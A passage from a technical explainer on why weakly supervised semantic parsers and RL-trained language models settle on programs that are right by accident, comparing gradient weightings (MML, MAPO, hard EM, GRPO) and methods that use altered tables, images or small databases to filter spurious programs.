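The first search found consistent programs for 51% of the training sentences, and the parser trained on them judged 64.0% of the development examples correctly. When the limit reached 16 steps, these figures were 73% and 85.4%. Raising it to 18 did not improve accuracy further. The parser could handle "There is a tower with four blocks" after the first round, but it needed the later rounds for "The tower with three blocks has a yellow block over a black block".

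Much of this seems to come from starting with short programs. A parser that began its beam search with random weights scored 56.4% on the test set, about the same as always giving the more common answer, while one that had first learned from the short programs scored 77.7%. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the short programs, because Dasigi and colleagues used a small word list to choose among them, so the second parser also benefited from some knowledge of English.

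On WikiTableQuestions, accuracy rose by less, from 40.0% to 43.1%, even though the share of training questions with a consistent program fell from 83.3% in the exhaustive search to about 71% in the later rounds. Accuracy may have risen because the later programs were better. The share of questions for which a search finds a consistent program is therefore a poor guide to how useful the search is.

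### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained language model already tends to produce well-formed and sensible attempts. Developers who train it with verifiable rewards usually sample complete solutions from it instead of keeping a beam of partial ones. The model's existing knowledge provides much of the guidance that the older parsers got from types, word lists and short programs.

The search still fails if the model almost never succeeds. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that produced it about 3.5% of the time before training made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. At these starting rates, a group of eight attempts would include at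 least one success about 25% of the time for the larger model and about 4% for the smaller one.

The two models differ in size as well as starting rate, but Clay and colleagues also changed the starting rate directly. Models they first trained to produce the quotation learned quickly from the reward, and models they trained to avoid it did not learn at all. Rewarding a model for getting closer to the target can overcome this obstacle, much as reward shaping did for the agent that moved blocks.

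*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that the chance of drawing a correct solution falls exponentially with its length, the same effect that favoured short programs. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step solution succeeds 35% of the time and a 50-step solution 0.5% of the time. One remedy in the survey is a curriculum of increasingly difficult problems, which resembles Dasigi and colleagues' gradual increase in program length.

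The rich can still get richer, too. In *group-relative* training, a widely used method, the model makes N attempts at a problem, and the update depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the rewards are equal and nothing changes. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often an update takes place without including any example of a rare kind of successful solution:

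P = (1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Here μ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and τ is the probability that it succeeds in the rare way. The first term is the probability that no attempt succeeds in the rare way. The other two terms subtract the cases where every attempt succeeds in a common way or every attempt fails, since neither case produces an update.

Suppose half of all attempts at a problem succeed, but only 5% of attempts succeed in the rare way. With two attempts, the chance P that a group produces an update but contains no rare solution is 45%. It rises to 66% with eight attempts and falls to 19% with 32. Very small groups often produce no update, and large groups usually include the rare solution, so the risk is greatest at intermediate sizes, which are often used because computing is limited. If the common solutions reach the right answer by accident and the rare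 ones by sound reasoning, most updates with eight attempts will strengthen accidental solutions from groups that contain no sound one.

Researchers measure the narrowing with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) calls coverage. Plyusov and colleagues found that groups of eight gave better results than groups of two on the first attempt, but worse ones when the model had 256 attempts. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) cites evidence that a model can fall behind its untrained version when both have enough attempts. Some researchers conclude that this kind of training mainly makes existing solutions more likely. Others report that long or carefully scaled training extends what a model can solve. Plyusov and colleagues treat the question as open.

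Several recent methods widen the search by changing what the model tries. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) emphasizes variety early in a solution, because the first tokens set its direction. Losing "yellow" at the first step of beam search was so harmful for the same reason. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) steers the model at the ends of sentences where many continuations are about equally likely. The weak-model method adds partial solutions from smaller models, which make different attempts from the model being trained. It beat ordinary training in most of the researchers' tests.

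*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to dynamic programming on denotations. A problem has far fewer plausible final answers than solutions, so the method gives a bonus for answers that the model has rarely tried. This improved pass@k at every k tested. But the bonus depends only on the answer, so once a spurious solution has reached the right answer, the bonus does not further encourage exploration for a correct solution with the same answer. Pasupat and Liang's method also groups programs by result, but its second pass recovers every program in the group.

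## Why does training settle on programs that are right by accident?

Even when the search finds the correct program, it also finds spurious programs that earn the same reward, so training still has to make the correct one the most probable. The usual training rules often favor a spurious program instead, because they give the largest boost to whichever rewarded program is already the most probable.

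### Two objectives with one gradient

Guu and colleagues explain this by comparing the two standard training methods. Let R(z) be 1 if program z gives the recorded result and 0 otherwise. For a training example x, which includes the sentence and the world, the total probability that the policy gives to consistent programs is

G(x) = Σ_z R(z) p(z | x)

G(x) is the *expected reward*, the average reward the policy would receive over many attempts at the example. It is also the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of reaching the recorded result by any program. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of G(x) over the examples, whereas maximum marginal likelihood maximises the product.

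Suppose G is 0.5 for one example and 0.001 for another. Adding 0.001 to either value raises the sum by the same amount, but it doubles the product if added to the smaller value and multiplies it by only 1.002 if added to the larger. Maximum marginal likelihood therefore gives far more weight to examples that the parser rarely gets right.

Training moves the policy's parameters along the gradient, ∇, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of G(x) is Σ_z R(z) p(z | x) ∇log p(z | x). Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of its logarithms, and the gradient of log G is the gradient of G divided by G. Both objectives therefore have a gradient of the form

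Σ_x Σ_z q(z) R(z) ∇log p(z | x)

Here q(z) is the *gradient weight*, which sets how strongly a training step raises the probability of program z. For expected reward, q(z) = p(z | x). For maximum marginal likelihood, q(z) = p(z | x) / G(x), so the weights of the consistent programs sum to 1 in every example.

On any single example, then, the two methods update the model in the same direction. The only difference is that maximum marginal likelihood takes a longer step when success is rare. This keeps easy examples from dominating training, but it doesn't favor a correct program over a spurious one in the same example.

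### A spurious program with a head start

Suppose the search has found two rewarded programs, a spurious one with probability 0.1 and the correct one with probability 0.001. Short programs can easily start with a lead this large. Dividing each probability by G, which is 0.101, gives the spurious program 99% of the push and the correct one 1%.

Guu and colleagues' remedy is to flatten the weights with an exponent β between 0 and 1:

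q_β(z) = q(z)^β / Σ_z′ q(z′)^β

The q on the right is the marginal-likelihood weight, and the sum runs over the rewarded programs. With β = 0.25, the 100-to-1 ratio shrinks to the fourth root of 100, about 3.2 to 1.

| Rule | Weight of spurious program | Weight of correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Maximum marginal likelihood (β = 1) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Smoothed, β = 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
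| Equal weights, β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose a policy keeps a separate score for each program and turns the scores into probabilities as the Windows system did. When the weights add up to 1, a training step of size η raises the score of a rewarded program by η(q(z) − p(z)). Under maximum marginal likelihood, the spurious program gains 0.89η and the correct one 0.009η, so the spurious program's lead grows and the next step is more lopsided. With β = 0.25, the gains are 0.66η and 0.24η, so the lead grows more slowly. Of these weightings, only equal weights shrink the lead, with gains of 0.40η and 0.50η.

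Even if the search found every program that produces the right result, this feedback loop could still keep the correct program far less probable than programs that are right by accident.

### When other sentences outvote the accident

A real parser uses the same parameters for every sentence instead of keeping a separate score for each program, so what it learns from one scene affects how it reads the next. If many sentences mention a yellow hat, the program that looks for a yellow hat earns a reward in all of them. Spurious programs pick out the right man by his red shirt in one scene and by something else in another. Guu and colleagues expect these accidents to partly cancel out, while the correct readings reinforce one another.

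The weights determine how many scenes the correct reading needs to outweigh a spurious one. Suppose every scene has two rewarded programs with the probabilities above, and the spurious one is different each time. Under maximum marginal likelihood, the correct reading needs 100 scenes for its total weight to match that of a single spurious reading. It needs only four scenes to overtake a spurious reading with β = 0.25, and two with equal weights.

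But spurious programs can also resemble each other. Guu and colleagues found that a parser trained with ordinary beam search and maximum marginal likelihood referred to people only by their position in the row, never by shirt or hat. Although the position numbers changed from scene to scene, the programs all used position, so training on one example reinforced the same pattern in the others.

Equal weighting can also give the correct program very little weight, less than 0.1% if the search found all 1,600 or more consistent programs for an average SCONE example and only one was correct. Equal weighting therefore relies heavily on the spurious programs differing from each other.

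### What the weights did on SCONE

Guu and colleagues compared three ways of training the same network. One was REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method like the one that Branavan and colleagues used. Another was maximum marginal likelihood with ordinary beam search. The third combined smoothed weights with randomised beam search. The table gives their accuracy on five-command test examples:

| Training method | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
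|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 44.6 | 37.3 | 33.9 |
| Beam search, marginal likelihood | 47.3 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| Combined method | 52.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 |

The combined method gained most in Scene, which has many ways of referring to a person. In Tangrams, which uses only positions, REINFORCE did just as well. Each figure comes from the run that did best on validation data, so small differences mean little.

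Another experiment kept the randomised search fixed and changed only the weights. These scores are medians of five runs:

| Gradient weight | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Marginal likelihood (β = 1) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| β = 0 | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

No single exponent was best in all three domains. Equal weights raised accuracy by nine points in Scene but lowered it by eleven in Tangrams. In Alchemy the exponent hardly affected the final score, though training with equal weights reached a good score in half the time. Flattening the weights helps early in training, when the policy favours some programs mostly by chance, but later it discards what the policy has learned. Guu and colleagues suggest raising the exponent β towards 1 as training goes on.

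REINFORCE has the same objective as expected reward, yet it got respectable scores while expected reward got zeros. REINFORCE, too, made no progress until the researchers added random choices to its sampling, which also made its weights more even.

One training example shows what the parser can learn when the weights are not flattened. In the sentence, a man in purple with a red hat moves immediately to the right of a man in red with a yellow hat. After training with ordinary beam search and maximum marginal likelihood, the parser gave a probability of 0.887 to a program that moves the second person in the row to position 2. This program produces the right arrangement but ignores every colour in the sentence. The parser trained with the combined method gave its top two programs, both correct, probabilities of only 0.122 and 0.061. The parser that favoured the spurious program therefore had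 the higher expected reward on this example.

Changing the network's input can also limit the damage. In one version, the network took as input the objects that the partial program had picked out, instead of the program's tokens. If a spurious description picked out the right man, the network could still learn the rest of the command properly. With marginal-likelihood weights, this change raised the Scene score from 33.5 to 43.1, about as much as equal weighting did.

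### Remembering past successes

A parser can also lose a program it has already found, because a method that learns only from fresh samples forgets any success that it doesn't soon draw again. Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, stored every rewarded program in a memory buffer for its question. Their method, MAPO, splits the expected reward into two parts:

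expected reward = P × (average reward inside the buffer) + (1 − P) × (average reward outside it)

P is the total probability the policy gives to the stored programs. The learner can calculate the first part from the buffer and needs random samples only for the second part, which makes the gradient less noisy.

At the start of training P is close to zero, so the stored programs would have almost no influence. MAPO therefore replaces P with a minimum value, α, whenever P is smaller. The gradient weight of a stored program works out to

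max(P, α) × p(z) / P

When P is above α, the weight is p(z), as in ordinary expected reward. When P is below α, it is α times the marginal-likelihood weight. MAPO therefore behaves like a gentler form of maximum marginal likelihood on hard questions and like expected reward on the rest. It also fills the buffer systematically by never trying the same program twice.

MAPO avoids giving stored programs equal weights because a program such as 2 + 2 would then count as much as 2 × 2 for the question "what is two times two". The researchers tested this choice with the same network on WikiTableQuestions and on WikiSQL, a larger set of simpler questions about Wikipedia tables. The scores are development accuracy, averaged over five runs:

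| Training method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | below 10 | below 10 |
| Equal weights on stored programs | 36.8 | 70.1 |
| Most probable stored program only | 39.3 | 70.2 |
| Maximum marginal likelihood | 39.7 | 70.7 |
| MAPO | 42.3 | 72.2 |

Without either the minimum weight or the systematic search, MAPO also fell below 10%. On test questions, combinations of ten MAPO models reached 46.3% on WikiTableQuestions and 74.9% on WikiSQL.

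Liang and colleagues conclude that expected reward is the better objective, whereas Guu and colleagues argue for maximum marginal likelihood. Their results are compatible. Expected reward failed on SCONE because the parser could not start learning, and MAPO's minimum weight removes that obstacle. Later in training, expected reward may have an advantage. If the search has found only spurious programs for a question, maximum marginal likelihood gives that question as much total weight as any other, whereas MAPO gives it less while those programs remain improbable.

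MAPO still doesn't change the relative weights of programs for the same question. In the example with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the spurious program would get 100 times the weight of the correct one, whatever the value of α.

### Committing to one program

Flattening the weights spreads the training update over many programs. The opposite policy is to put all the weight on one rewarded program. On some datasets this works much better, even though the chosen program could easily be spurious when most of the candidates are.

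Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, showed that the common training methods are all cases of a single update:

Δ = Σ_z w(z) [∇score(z) − Σ_z′ c(z′) ∇score(z′)]

The *intensity* w(z) sets how strongly training pushes program z up, and the *competing distribution* c sets which programs it pushes down in exchange. In maximum marginal likelihood, w is the gradient weight and c is the policy itself, so training pushes every program down in proportion to its probability. A *margin method* gives an intensity of 1 to the highest-scoring program with the right answer. It pushes down only the programs with worse answers whose scores come too close to that program's. The researchers' own variant, MAVER, pushes all of these programs down equally, while the older margin method pushes down only the one that violates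 the margin most.

The test data for the methods were sequences of related questions about tables. One question is "what nation scored the most points", and the answer is England. The correct program looks for the highest number of points. A spurious program gets the same answer by looking for the player Karen Andrew, who is English and happens to have scored the most.

To steer the search away from such programs, they also tried *policy shaping*, which favours programs whose words match the question. The hints included 40 word pairs, such as "most" with the Max operator. The scores are test accuracy:

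| Training method | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Maximum marginal likelihood | 31.0 | 32.3 |
| Equal weights (β = 0) | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| All weight on the top program (β = ∞) | 41.6 | 45.2 |
| Margin method | 43.2 | 46.9 |
| MAVER | 43.7 | 49.7 |

Putting all the weight on the top program scored more than ten points higher than maximum marginal likelihood, whereas in Scene equal weights had done best. Misra and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the search. If the search usually ranks a correct program first, the learner should put all the weight on that program, and otherwise it should spread the weight over several. The hints support this, since they helped the methods that put all the weight on one program and made little difference to the others.

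Committing to one program helped even when the search was unreliable, though. Without hints, MAVER's top program was spurious for 53 of the 100 training examples that the researchers checked, yet MAVER still beat every method that hedged. Hints cut the number to 23. When the researchers built the same hints into the parser itself, development accuracy fell from 44.1% to 37.1%, so the hints were useful for choosing training programs but too crude for answering questions.

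Committing to one solution is safer still when the list of candidates is better. In *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, Min, Chen and colleagues (2019) listed, before training, all the solutions of a limited form that give the right answer. At each step, their learner picks the listed solution to which the model gives the highest probability and trains on it as if it were correct. This method, called *hard expectation-maximisation*, has the same weights as β = ∞, though the researchers mixed in some marginal-likelihood updates to keep the model from settling too early.

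They prefer it to maximum marginal likelihood for two reasons. First, a model can maximise the total probability of the list by favouring any solution on it, including the spurious ones. Second, the model has to give one solution at test time, so it makes sense to train it to prefer one.

On WikiSQL, hard expectation-maximisation reached 83.9% on the test set, against 70.5% for maximum marginal likelihood with the same network. That network scored 86.2% when trained on annotated queries, so hard expectation-maximisation closed most of the gap between marginal likelihood and training on annotated queries. MAPO scored 72.4% in the same comparison but used a different network, so its lower score is not due to the training rule alone. On questions that require arithmetic on numbers in a passage, hard expectation-maximisation beat marginal likelihood by 13 points with one network but by only about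 one point with another.

One of these questions asks how many yards longer Rob Bironas' longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. The answer is 4, and the list includes the correct equation, 40 − 36, as well as 41 − 37 and 10 − 6. The model first gave them all similar, small probabilities, then gradually gave 40 − 36 a higher probability than the others. Nothing in this example favours that equation, so the change must have come from other questions.

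The WikiSQL predictions also suggest that the model reached most of its right answers through correct queries. Of the 7,110 development questions it answered correctly, 88.5% had a query identical to the annotators'. The other 11.5% include queries equivalent to the annotators', cases where the annotation was wrong, and spurious queries.

Liang and colleagues tested a version of this method on WikiSQL, and it did slightly worse than maximum marginal likelihood. The method can only work if the correct program is among the candidates. Their buffers held only the programs found in a search of 1,000 per question, while Min and colleagues considered every query of a form that covers 99% of the development questions.

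### Equal credit, unequal sampling

The usual form of group-relative training for language models is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). In a group of N attempts at a problem, attempt i gets the credit

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets a credit of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. All the successes in the group get the same credit, which looks like the equal weighting that Guu and colleagues proposed.

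But the model samples attempts in proportion to their probability. In eight attempts, a solution with probability 0.1 appears 0.8 times on average, and one with probability 0.001 appears 0.008 times. Over many groups, the more common solution gets 100 times as much credit, as it would under expected reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes only how much weight each problem gets. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each method by the weight it gives to a problem that the model solves with probability p. *RL2ML* (2026) gives the two extremes as 1 for expected reward and 1/p for maximum likelihood. GRPO's weight is roughly 1/√(p(1 − p)). For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the three weights are 1, 100 and about 10.

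*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* brings training closer to 1/p weighting by dividing the total update from successful attempts by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. With a perfect checker to pick out correct attempts, this made sampling at test time up to 20 times as efficient as with GRPO. The update is still an average over the successes the model happens to draw, so it still favors a common solution over a rare one to the same problem.

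Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, worked out how this advantage grows. If two correct solutions have probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio at each step is

η × A × N × (π₁ − π₂)

where A is the credit for a success and η is the step size. The change is positive whenever the first solution is ahead, and it gets larger as the lead grows. A solution with a probability far below 1/N hardly ever appears in a group. It then gets no credit, and it loses probability as the solutions that do appear gain it. With N = 8, a solution with probability 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups.

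The objective doesn't discourage the model from settling on one correct solution. It depends only on the total probability of correct solutions, so a model that always gives the same one scores as well as a model that varies. In a small simulation where the correct outputs started out equally likely, GRPO still concentrated on one of them at random.

### How much do language models lose?

*ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same concentration in a model trained on mathematics problems. After GRPO, the model's correct solutions were mostly ones it was already likely to produce before training. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved on five benchmarks fell from 59.7% to 46.2% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Two Qwen models improved slightly on average, so GRPO does not always cause such a drop.

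Plyusov and colleagues measured the effect of group size on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The scores are average percentages on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Training with groups of eight more than tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts each, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. The researchers also tracked a fixed set of correct solutions to which the untrained model gave a low probability. Training with groups of eight lowered the probability of these solutions further, and did so more than training with groups of two or 32.

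A model may solve fewer problems with many attempts because it has lost alternative solutions to the same problem, or because it has lost the answers to some problems entirely while getting better at others. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes in which only one sequence of moves counted as correct. The score for many attempts could still fall, through the second kind of loss. The mathematics scores probably reflect both kinds.

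Plyusov and colleagues' remedy multiplies the credit by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of the group that succeeded, so that problems the model already solves easily have less influence. With groups of eight, this raised the score for 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3% and slightly raised the score for one attempt.

Other remedies change the balance between solutions to the same problem. Lochab and colleagues mix the usual weights with equal ones, much as Guu and colleagues flattened theirs. An even mix would change weights of 0.99 and 0.01 to about 0.75 and 0.25. In tests on three models, their method raised the average share of problems solved in 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same for two models and fell by two points for the third.

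Park and colleagues give less weight to solutions that they expect the model to produce often. Exact repeats are rare in long solutions, so they estimate how often the model would produce a solution from the average probability of its tokens. Their method brought the Llama model back up to 57.5%, slightly below its untrained version.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) groups similar solutions and reduces the credit that large groups get. Doubling a group's size multiplies its credit by about 1.65, compared with 2 under GRPO. The gain in coverage was small. On 90 competition problems with 256 attempts each, the new method solved eight that GRPO missed and missed four that GRPO solved. In most of these cases, only one or two attempts were correct.

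All these methods count a solution as correct if the checker accepts it. If a problem has one sound solution and nine that reach the answer by luck, a model that spread its probability equally over all ten would be right by luck 90% of the time. Equal weighting protects a rare solution whether or not it is sound, so it doesn't stop a model from answering "two times two" with 2 + 2.

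## How far do extra test worlds separate correct programs from spurious ones?

A program that gets the right answer by accident in one world will usually get a wrong answer in another, so testing it in a second world with a known answer can show that it is spurious. The number of spurious programs researchers catch this way depends on which worlds they try and who works out the right answers for those worlds.

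### Altering the tables

Pasupat and Liang tested programs on *fictitious worlds*, which are altered copies of the original table. A computer makes each copy by refilling every column with random draws from that column's entries. If the entries in a column all differ, each can appear only once. Otherwise, an entry may appear more or less often than before. Any entry the question mentions has to appear somewhere, because a program about first places would be useless in a table without "1st". A column that was in order stays in order, so the years still run from earliest to latest.

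Keeping each column's sort order also preserves some coincidences that let spurious programs give the right answer. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *It was the training data pruning too!*, discuss the question "which country won the highest number of gold medals" and a spurious program that returns the country in the first row. The program is right because the table ranks the countries by medals. If the medal column stays in descending order, the first row has the highest number in every altered table, so the test cannot distinguish this program from a correct one.

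Pasupat and Liang ran every consistent program on 30 altered tables and grouped programs that gave the same 30 answers into an *equivalence class*. The roughly 25,000 consistent programs for an average question formed 1,237 classes. For instance, the two correct programs, one using row number and the other using the latest year, share a class because the years stay in order. Using 300 tables instead of 30 separated only 5% of programs from their original class, so more tables of this kind would add little.

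A computer can run all the programs on an altered table, but this doesn't show which result is right, so a person has to answer the question again from that table. With 30 tables for each of the 14,152 training questions, that would require about 425,000 new answers. Pasupat and Liang therefore asked people about only five tables per question, choosing those they expected to rule out the most programs.

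### Which tables should people answer?

Suppose that the programs for "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" form just three classes, and that two altered tables are available:

| Class | Answer on first table | Answer on second table |
|---|---|---|
| Last first place (correct) | China | Finland |
| First place with the longest time | Germany | China |
| Other spurious programs | China | China |

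If a person looks at the first table and answers "China", the second class drops out but the other two remain. The second table separates the first class from the other two. Pasupat and Liang measure how much doubt a choice of tables would leave on average:

remaining uncertainty = (1/|Q|) Σ_F |F| log₂ |F|

Q is the set of all classes, and |Q| is the number of classes in it. The chosen tables divide Q into groups. Each group F contains the classes that give the same answers on all the chosen tables, and |F| is the number of classes in the group. If every class is equally likely to be the correct one, the correct class lies in group F with probability |F|/|Q|. The person's answers then leave |F| classes to choose from, which is an uncertainty of log₂ |F| bits. (One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.)

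With no altered table, all three classes are in one group, and the uncertainty is (1/3) × 3 × log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The first table splits them into a group of two and a group of one. Since log₂ 2 is 1 and log₂ 1 is 0, this leaves (1/3) × (2 × 1 + 1 × 0), or 0.67 bits. The second table alone also leaves 0.67 bits. With both tables, each class is in its own group, and the uncertainty is 0.

A real question with 1,237 classes starts at about 10.3 bits. A computer can try all 142,506 ways to choose five tables out of 30 and keep the best.

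### What five tables removed

Pasupat and Liang wrote a correct program by hand for each of 252 questions. They first used these programs to answer the questions on the chosen tables, which shows how well the method works when every answer is correct. The answers ruled out 98.3% of the spurious programs, but only 32.7% of the questions were left with a single class of programs, and 51.3% with three classes or fewer. When the researchers picked the five tables at random, these last two figures fell to 22.6% and 36.5%.

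Removing 98.3% of the spurious programs can still leave many, because there are so many to begin with. The correct class contained about 3,000 programs on average. If a question has 25,000 consistent programs and 3,000 of them are correct, the five tables would leave about 370 spurious ones and raise the correct share from 12% to 89%. The leftover classes were mostly small and contained odd programs, such as the one that subtracts a year from the last row. But a learner that favours whichever rewarded program is already most probable could still settle on one short spurious program that remains.

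The researchers then used crowd workers' answers to 177 questions for which at least two workers had agreed on the answer from the original table. The workers' answers eliminated every program for 11.3% of the questions, and eliminated the correct class but left others for another 9%. The filter therefore lost the correct class on about a fifth of the questions. Some workers made mistakes, and some read the question differently on the new table. Some altered tables also made no sense, listing people who died before they were born. On the remaining questions, the filter removed 92.1% of the spurious programs, which would leave about 1,700 in the example above.

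A more lenient rule keeps any program whose answers differ from the workers' on at most one table. A single mistake can no longer eliminate the correct program, and the share of questions that lost every program dropped to 3%. But the rule also keeps spurious programs that fail on only one table, so the share of spurious programs removed fell to 78%. In the example, about 4,800 spurious programs would remain, more than the 3,000 correct ones.

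Pasupat and Liang did not train a parser on the filtered programs, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues did, apparently without knowing it. Mudrakarta and colleagues noticed that the parser with type constraints produced surprisingly few spurious programs, and learned from Pasupat that its training programs came from a list he and Liang had already filtered. When they retrained the parser with the same settings on an unfiltered list, its accuracy on WikiTableQuestions fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The filter may also explain why keeping only the shortest programs harmed that parser so little, since it would already have removed many short spurious ones.

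### Four images for every sentence

The image sentences that Goldman and colleagues and Dasigi and colleagues used come from the NLVR dataset (Cornell Natural Language for Visual Reasoning), which was built with several worlds for each sentence. Suhr, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning*, generated images of three boxes containing coloured shapes. They began with two unrelated images and made a partner for each by rearranging its objects among the boxes. A worker who saw all four images had to write one sentence that was true of the first two and false of their partners.

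A program that checks only which objects an image contains gives the same answer for both partners, so it must be wrong about one of them. *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis* (2019) describes the design as a guard against models that use only the sentence or only the image. The guard seems to have worked, since on the public test set a model that saw only the sentences scored 57.2% and one that saw only the images scored 56.1%, both close to the 56.2% from always answering "true".

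Workers then rechecked each sentence against each image, and 8.2% of the labels changed, so some sentences do not divide the images evenly. Writing and checking 3,962 usable sentences cost $5,526, or about $1.40 a sentence.

Goldman and colleagues measured how much it helps to accept only programs that are right about all four images, which a random guess manages one time in 16. For comparison, they trained a version that earned a reward for each image separately:

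| Reward | Single images judged correctly | Sentences right on all four images |
|---|---|---|
| All four images together | 85.7% | 67.4% |
| Each image separately | 58.2% | 11.2% |

Always answering "true" would get 55.3% of these development images right, so the version with separate rewards had learned almost nothing. But four images aren't enough on their own. If a search produces 10,000 wrong programs whose true-or-false answers are random, about 625 will be right on all four images. When Goldman and colleagues kept the four-image reward but removed the techniques that let the parser learn from similar sentences, accuracy was 53.2%.

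NLVR's images also have a disadvantage compared with the altered tables. Suhr and colleagues had to finalize the images before any parser had proposed a program, so they could not choose ones on which the competing programs disagree.

### Small databases for people who cannot program

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea to produce annotated programs without programmers. The programs are queries in SQL, the standard database language. One example is the request "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets". A plausible but wrong query returns every first name shared by a cat owner and a dog owner. Even an expert can miss the mistake. But in a tiny database where Alice Jones owns only a dog and Alice Smith owns only a cat, the query returns "Alice", which anyone can see is wrong because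 neither Alice owns both.

Their system, APEL, starts with candidate queries from Codex, a language model for writing code. It groups queries that give the same results on 1,000 random databases, keeps the 16 most frequent groups, and uses each group's frequency as its starting probability. It then looks for a database of at most 30 records on which the likely candidates disagree, again scoring databases by the expected drop in uncertainty. To find one, it generates many large random databases, keeps the most informative, and deletes 5% of the records at a time. If a deletion makes the database less informative, it tries a different one.

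An annotator sees the question, the small database, up to six possible outputs and a "none of the above" option, but not the queries. The annotator answers up to three such problems in a row for each question.

After each answer, APEL multiplies each query's probability by the chance that the annotator would give that answer if the query were correct, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose two queries have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and give different outputs. Zhong and colleagues at first assumed that annotators know the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random. With three options, an annotator picks the right output with probability 0.8 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.1. If the annotator picks the second query's output, that query's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.84. If the next annotator picks the first query's output, the probabilities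 return to 0.6 and 0.4, whereas strict elimination would have thrown out both queries.

The researchers recruited 11 university students with no computer science degree and no experience of SQL. The students labelled 240 questions from Spider, a dataset for which database experts had written the original queries. The databases they saw had eight records on average. The table shows the percentage of questions with a correct query, by Spider's own grades of difficulty:

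| Source of the query | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's most frequent query | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| Students using APEL | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Spider's experts | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| Any of the 16 candidates | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

The students matched the experts overall, although they chose the right output only 72% of the time. Combining their answers helped. APEL got 67% right when it instead used one random student per question and eliminated every query that disagreed with that student's answer.

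The comparison somewhat favors APEL. Two of the researchers set the standard by answering the same kind of problem in the same interface. They corrected 61 of the 240 expert queries, and the experts' 75% is the share they left unchanged. Errors that small databases expose well were therefore more likely to count against the experts. However, the researchers kept the original query whenever the question was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. Many of the experts' mistakes involved cases that their own database may not have contained, such as two people tying for youngest.

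Zhong and colleagues also tested the databases with a simulated annotator who never made a mistake, treating Spider's queries as correct. Using up to three small databases per question, with ten records in total, led to the right query 91% of the time. Showing the annotator results from Spider's original database once led to it 86% of the time, though that database had 33,295 records on average. Small databases can evidently separate queries that agree on a large one, if someone chooses the records for this purpose.

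Freely invented records can separate two queries that are both correct, which is a different problem from the one caused by columns that stay in order. Sorting people by age, youngest first, gives the same list as sorting them by date of birth, latest first. But APEL could find a database in which the two lists differ, because the database's rules didn't require ages to match birthdays. Such a database also confuses annotators. Altered worlds need to break the accidental patterns in the data and keep the necessary ones, and a computer can't always distinguish them.

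### When a language model supplies the answer

Developers now often have a language model write many candidate programs for one request and then pick one. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 look for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs, usually without asking a person for the right output. In *S** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a model writes inputs on which two programs should differ, the system runs both programs, and the model chooses the better one after seeing the outputs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters solved 85.7% with this system and 75.8% with a majority vote among its programs. The system also repairs programs before choosing, so the new inputs account for only part of the gain.

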